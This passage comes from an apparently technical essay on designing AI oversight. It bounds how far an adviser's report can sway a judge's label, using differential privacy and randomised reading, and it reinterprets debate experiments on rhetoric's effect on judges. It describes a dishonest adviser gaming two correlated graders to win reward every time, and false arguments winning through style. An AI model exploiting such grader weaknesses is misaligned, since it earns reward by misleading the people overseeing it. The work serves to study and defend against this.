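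If there are enough possible labels, a tester can miss even a complete difference between two distributions. Suppose a judge gives ten-digit scores, and the possible scores are split at random into two halves. The judge draws its scores from one half after one report and from the other half after another report. The halves don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, but a thousand scores from each would look alike to a tester who didn't know the split. A designer can avoid this problem by paying only on a yes-or-no verdict. The tester can then directly measure how much the verdicts differ between any two reports, although untested reports might still produce a larger difference.

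A measured gap can also be too large by chance, so the bottom of its confidence interval is a safer lower bound, especially when the tester has tried many reports and selected the largest gap.

### Limiting how much the judge uses the report

An upper bound must come from how the judging system works. Della Penna proposes using *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that no single input, here the adviser's report, can change the result by much. The judging system has privacy level δ if replacing any report with any other multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^δ.

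Under this privacy condition, leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ), which is 0.095 for δ = 0.1 and 0.63 for δ = 1. Suppose the label takes a given value with probability P after the real report and Q after a fixed placeholder, with P the larger. Privacy requires Q to be at least e^(−δ)P, so P − Q is at most (1 − e^(−δ))P, which can't exceed 1 − e^(−δ). The same argument works if Q is larger. The bound holds for every report, so the tester doesn't have to search for the most persuasive one.

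The certificate is less useful if the randomness is added after the verdict. To certify leakage below 0.075 by randomly reversing a yes-or-no verdict, the company would have to reverse it about 48% of the time. A truthful margin of 0.2 would then fall below 0.01. Reversing verdicts shrinks the leakage and the truthful margin by the same factor, so a judge that failed the condition before would still fail it. Any outside interest stays the same size, so it now easily outweighs the score.

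It is better to randomise whether the judge sees the report at all. Suppose the judge reads the report in a random share w of cases and sees only a placeholder in the rest. Leakage is then at most w, because the report can affect the label only when the judge reads it. This is the earlier random audit with the judge's own unaided verdict as the reference label, so it doesn't require an outside auditor. The table applies it to two of the judges from the first section:

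| Share of cases in which the judge reads the report | Sound judge, unequal influence: truth's lead | Sound judge, equal influence: accuracy with truthful advice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −10 points | 85% |
| 50% | 5 points | 77.5% |
| 10% | 17 points | 71.5% |
| 0% | 20 points | 70% |

With the judge in the middle column, advisers earn more by reporting truthfully as long as the share of reports the judge reads is below two-thirds. A designer who didn't know how easily that judge could be misled would have to keep that share below 10% to satisfy the general condition. As the last column shows, if the designer applied the same precaution to a judge who benefits from advice, the label would lose most of the 15 points of accuracy that truthful advice adds. Where the label is separate from the decision, the company can still read every report before it decides.

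This lottery also has a privacy level, δ, if the unaided judge sometimes gives each verdict. If the judge reads 10% of the reports and, when unaided, gives each verdict at least 40% of the time, δ is about 0.25. The privacy formula gives an upper bound on leakage of 0.22, while the direct argument gives 0.10. As with the ghost reference, the unaided judge may have a tilt even when leakage is low.

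### Two graders that look clean

Many companies would combine several graders, and testing each one separately can miss an adviser's influence on their grades taken together. In Della Penna's example, described earlier, two results each look like a fair coin toss, but they agree if the adviser is honest and differ if it isn't. Suppose these results are the pass-or-fail grades from two automated graders, and the adviser earns its reward if at least one grader passes its work. An honest adviser earns the reward half the time, because the graders either both pass its work or both fail it, while a dishonest adviser earns it every time, because exactly one of them passes its work each time.

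A tester can detect this by fixing the first grade and varying the report. If the first grader passed the work, the second always passes it when the adviser is honest and never when it isn't. No finite privacy level allows such a change, so the second grader could not be certified.

If each grader's privacy level holds whatever the earlier graders decided, the levels add up. Two graders with levels of 0.03 and 0.04 have a combined level of at most 0.07, which limits the leakage of the combined label to about 0.068. If the graders' results are independent given the report and decision, their separate leakages also give a bound, because the combined leakage is at most their sum. Even two different models can violate this independence condition if both read the same summary of the report.

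### Converting a published result into leakage

Experiments that weren't designed to measure leakage can still provide a rough estimate of it. In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, judges chose the side using rhetoric 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second. The following conversion is not from their paper. The first speaker won 67% of the time when it used rhetoric and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Two changes produce this 17-point difference, removing the opponent's rhetoric and adding the speaker's own. Each therefore accounts for 8.5 points on average, which matches the reported shift of 8.6 points, allowing for rounding.

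If the reference label is the verdict after a plain argument, leakage is at least about 0.086 for these judges and this material. With payments between 0 and 1 and no outside interest, the general condition then guarantees honesty only if truth's lead exceeds 2 × 0.086, or about 17 points. There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- Over the shift's 95% interval, the required lead ranges from about 6 to 28 points.
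- Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because of the way the researchers selected the debates.
- Verbosity added a reason and anchoring moved information, so the shift may not come from style alone.
- The shift is an average over four stories and many people, so the worst case could be much larger. The researchers planned for only five judges per altered debate, too few to identify that case reliably.

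The 17-point requirement is also stricter than this comparison needs. The baseline is the honest side's plain argument, so only the false side's gain matters, and that gain averages 8.6 points. Arguing for the truth is therefore better rewarded on average if the true side leads by more than 8.6 points in plain debates. The lead estimated earlier for this experiment is about half that.

Leakage includes useful influence. In the code debates described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic's first message made one judge 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. If the reference is the judge's verdict without the critic, leakage is at least 0.35, and the general condition requires truth to lead by more than 70 points, even though the critic made the judge much better at recognising wrong answers. When testers know the right answers, they should also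 compare what the adviser earns for an honest report with what it earns for the most successful false report they can find. This helps them distinguish useful influence from influence that makes lying profitable.

Testers can use the same comparison to find out whether a precaution helps. Among the participants who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been more careful readers, however. An experiment could show the same pairs of debates to two groups and give only one group a checklist directing attention to physical evidence. If the checklist protects judges, the rhetoric should move that group less, and truth's lead should be larger.
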